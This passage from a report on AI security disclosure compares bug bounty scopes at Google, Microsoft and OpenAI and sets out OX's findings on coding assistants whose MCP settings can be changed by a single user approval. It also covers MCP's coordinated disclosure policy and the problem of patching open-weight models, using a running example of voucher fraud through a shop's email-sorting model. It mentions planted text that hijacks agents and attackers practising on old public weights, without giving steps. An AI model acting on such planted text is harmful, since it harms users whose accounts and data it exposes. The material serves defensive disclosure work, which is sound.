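In October 2025, Google opened a programme that offered rewards for attacks that made its AI products act on a victim's account or leak the victim's data. It excluded jailbreaks, which it asked users to report through the product. Microsoft's severity classes, described earlier, also depend on the harm to another user. OpenAI's programme, opened in March 2026, covers planted text that hijacks its agents, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

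OpenAI's threshold saves its staff from investigating attacks that nobody can repeat. But it would exclude an attack that works 5% of the time, which a patient fraudster could still use. The shop's software firm should accept such reports and ask the researcher how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked.

Companies also disagree about whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability if the attack needs the user to click. OX reports that coding assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve a change to the MCP settings, and that their makers therefore do not consider it a vulnerability, even if the user does not know what the change will do. Among coding assistants, OX obtained a vulnerability number only for Windsurf, which needed no approval. When an attack needs a click, Microsoft lowers the severity rating but still counts the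 flaw as a vulnerability. Microsoft's approach is more sensible, because people often approve things they cannot see, as Eykholt and colleagues found.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's policy, researchers report flaws privately, and the maintainers who receive a report check whether the official libraries in other programming languages have the same problem. They try to publish the fixes together so that a fix in one library does not reveal an unrepaired flaw in another. The project also has a security group that passes questions to the team that owns the affected part. The shop's suppliers could copy this on a small scale by each naming one person who receives reports and knows whom to call next.

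None of these programmes would necessarily cover the voucher fraud. The model company could correctly say that its model did not issue the vouchers. A researcher who found the fault would need a contact address for reporting it to the software firm, and a promise that the firm would not sue anyone who tested in good faith.

### When the model's weights are public

The makers of DocsGPT and Letta had already fixed their own online services, but OX's advisory still listed the versions that customers ran themselves as affected. The same thing happens with language models whose developers publish the weights.

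If the model company runs the model on its own servers, it can replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a better version, warn people about the old one and ask websites to stop offering it, but the old copies keep working. The company may not know who has them, and it receives no logs from them, so it can't see an attack or measure how many users have updated.

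The duty to update therefore moves to whoever runs the copy. In the running example, the software firm downloaded the small model that sorts incoming mail. If the model runs on the firm's servers, the firm can replace it for every shop in an afternoon. If the firm installed it on a computer in the shop, the shop may have to install the new version, and somebody has to tell the shop that the new version exists. The row for downloaded components in the responsibility table should list the person who watches for warnings and the person who can switch the model off.

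Replacing a model can take more work than updating ordinary software. If the software firm fine-tuned the old weights on retail emails, it must usually repeat that training on the new weights and test the result. A third company may have published an adapted version of the same model under another name without mentioning the fault. A record of each model's origin, including the model it was adapted from, lets the firm check whether a warning applies.

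Attackers can practise on a model's old weights unobserved, then attack anyone who has not updated. A company that cannot replace a faulty model quickly should reduce what the model is allowed to do, for example by sending staff every email it marks as urgent or already approved.

After an attack, public weights also let the software firm keep the exact version that failed and rerun the attack on it years later. No supplier can withdraw that version or change it without notice. With a hosted model, the firm needs the model company's help to keep the version and rerun the attack.
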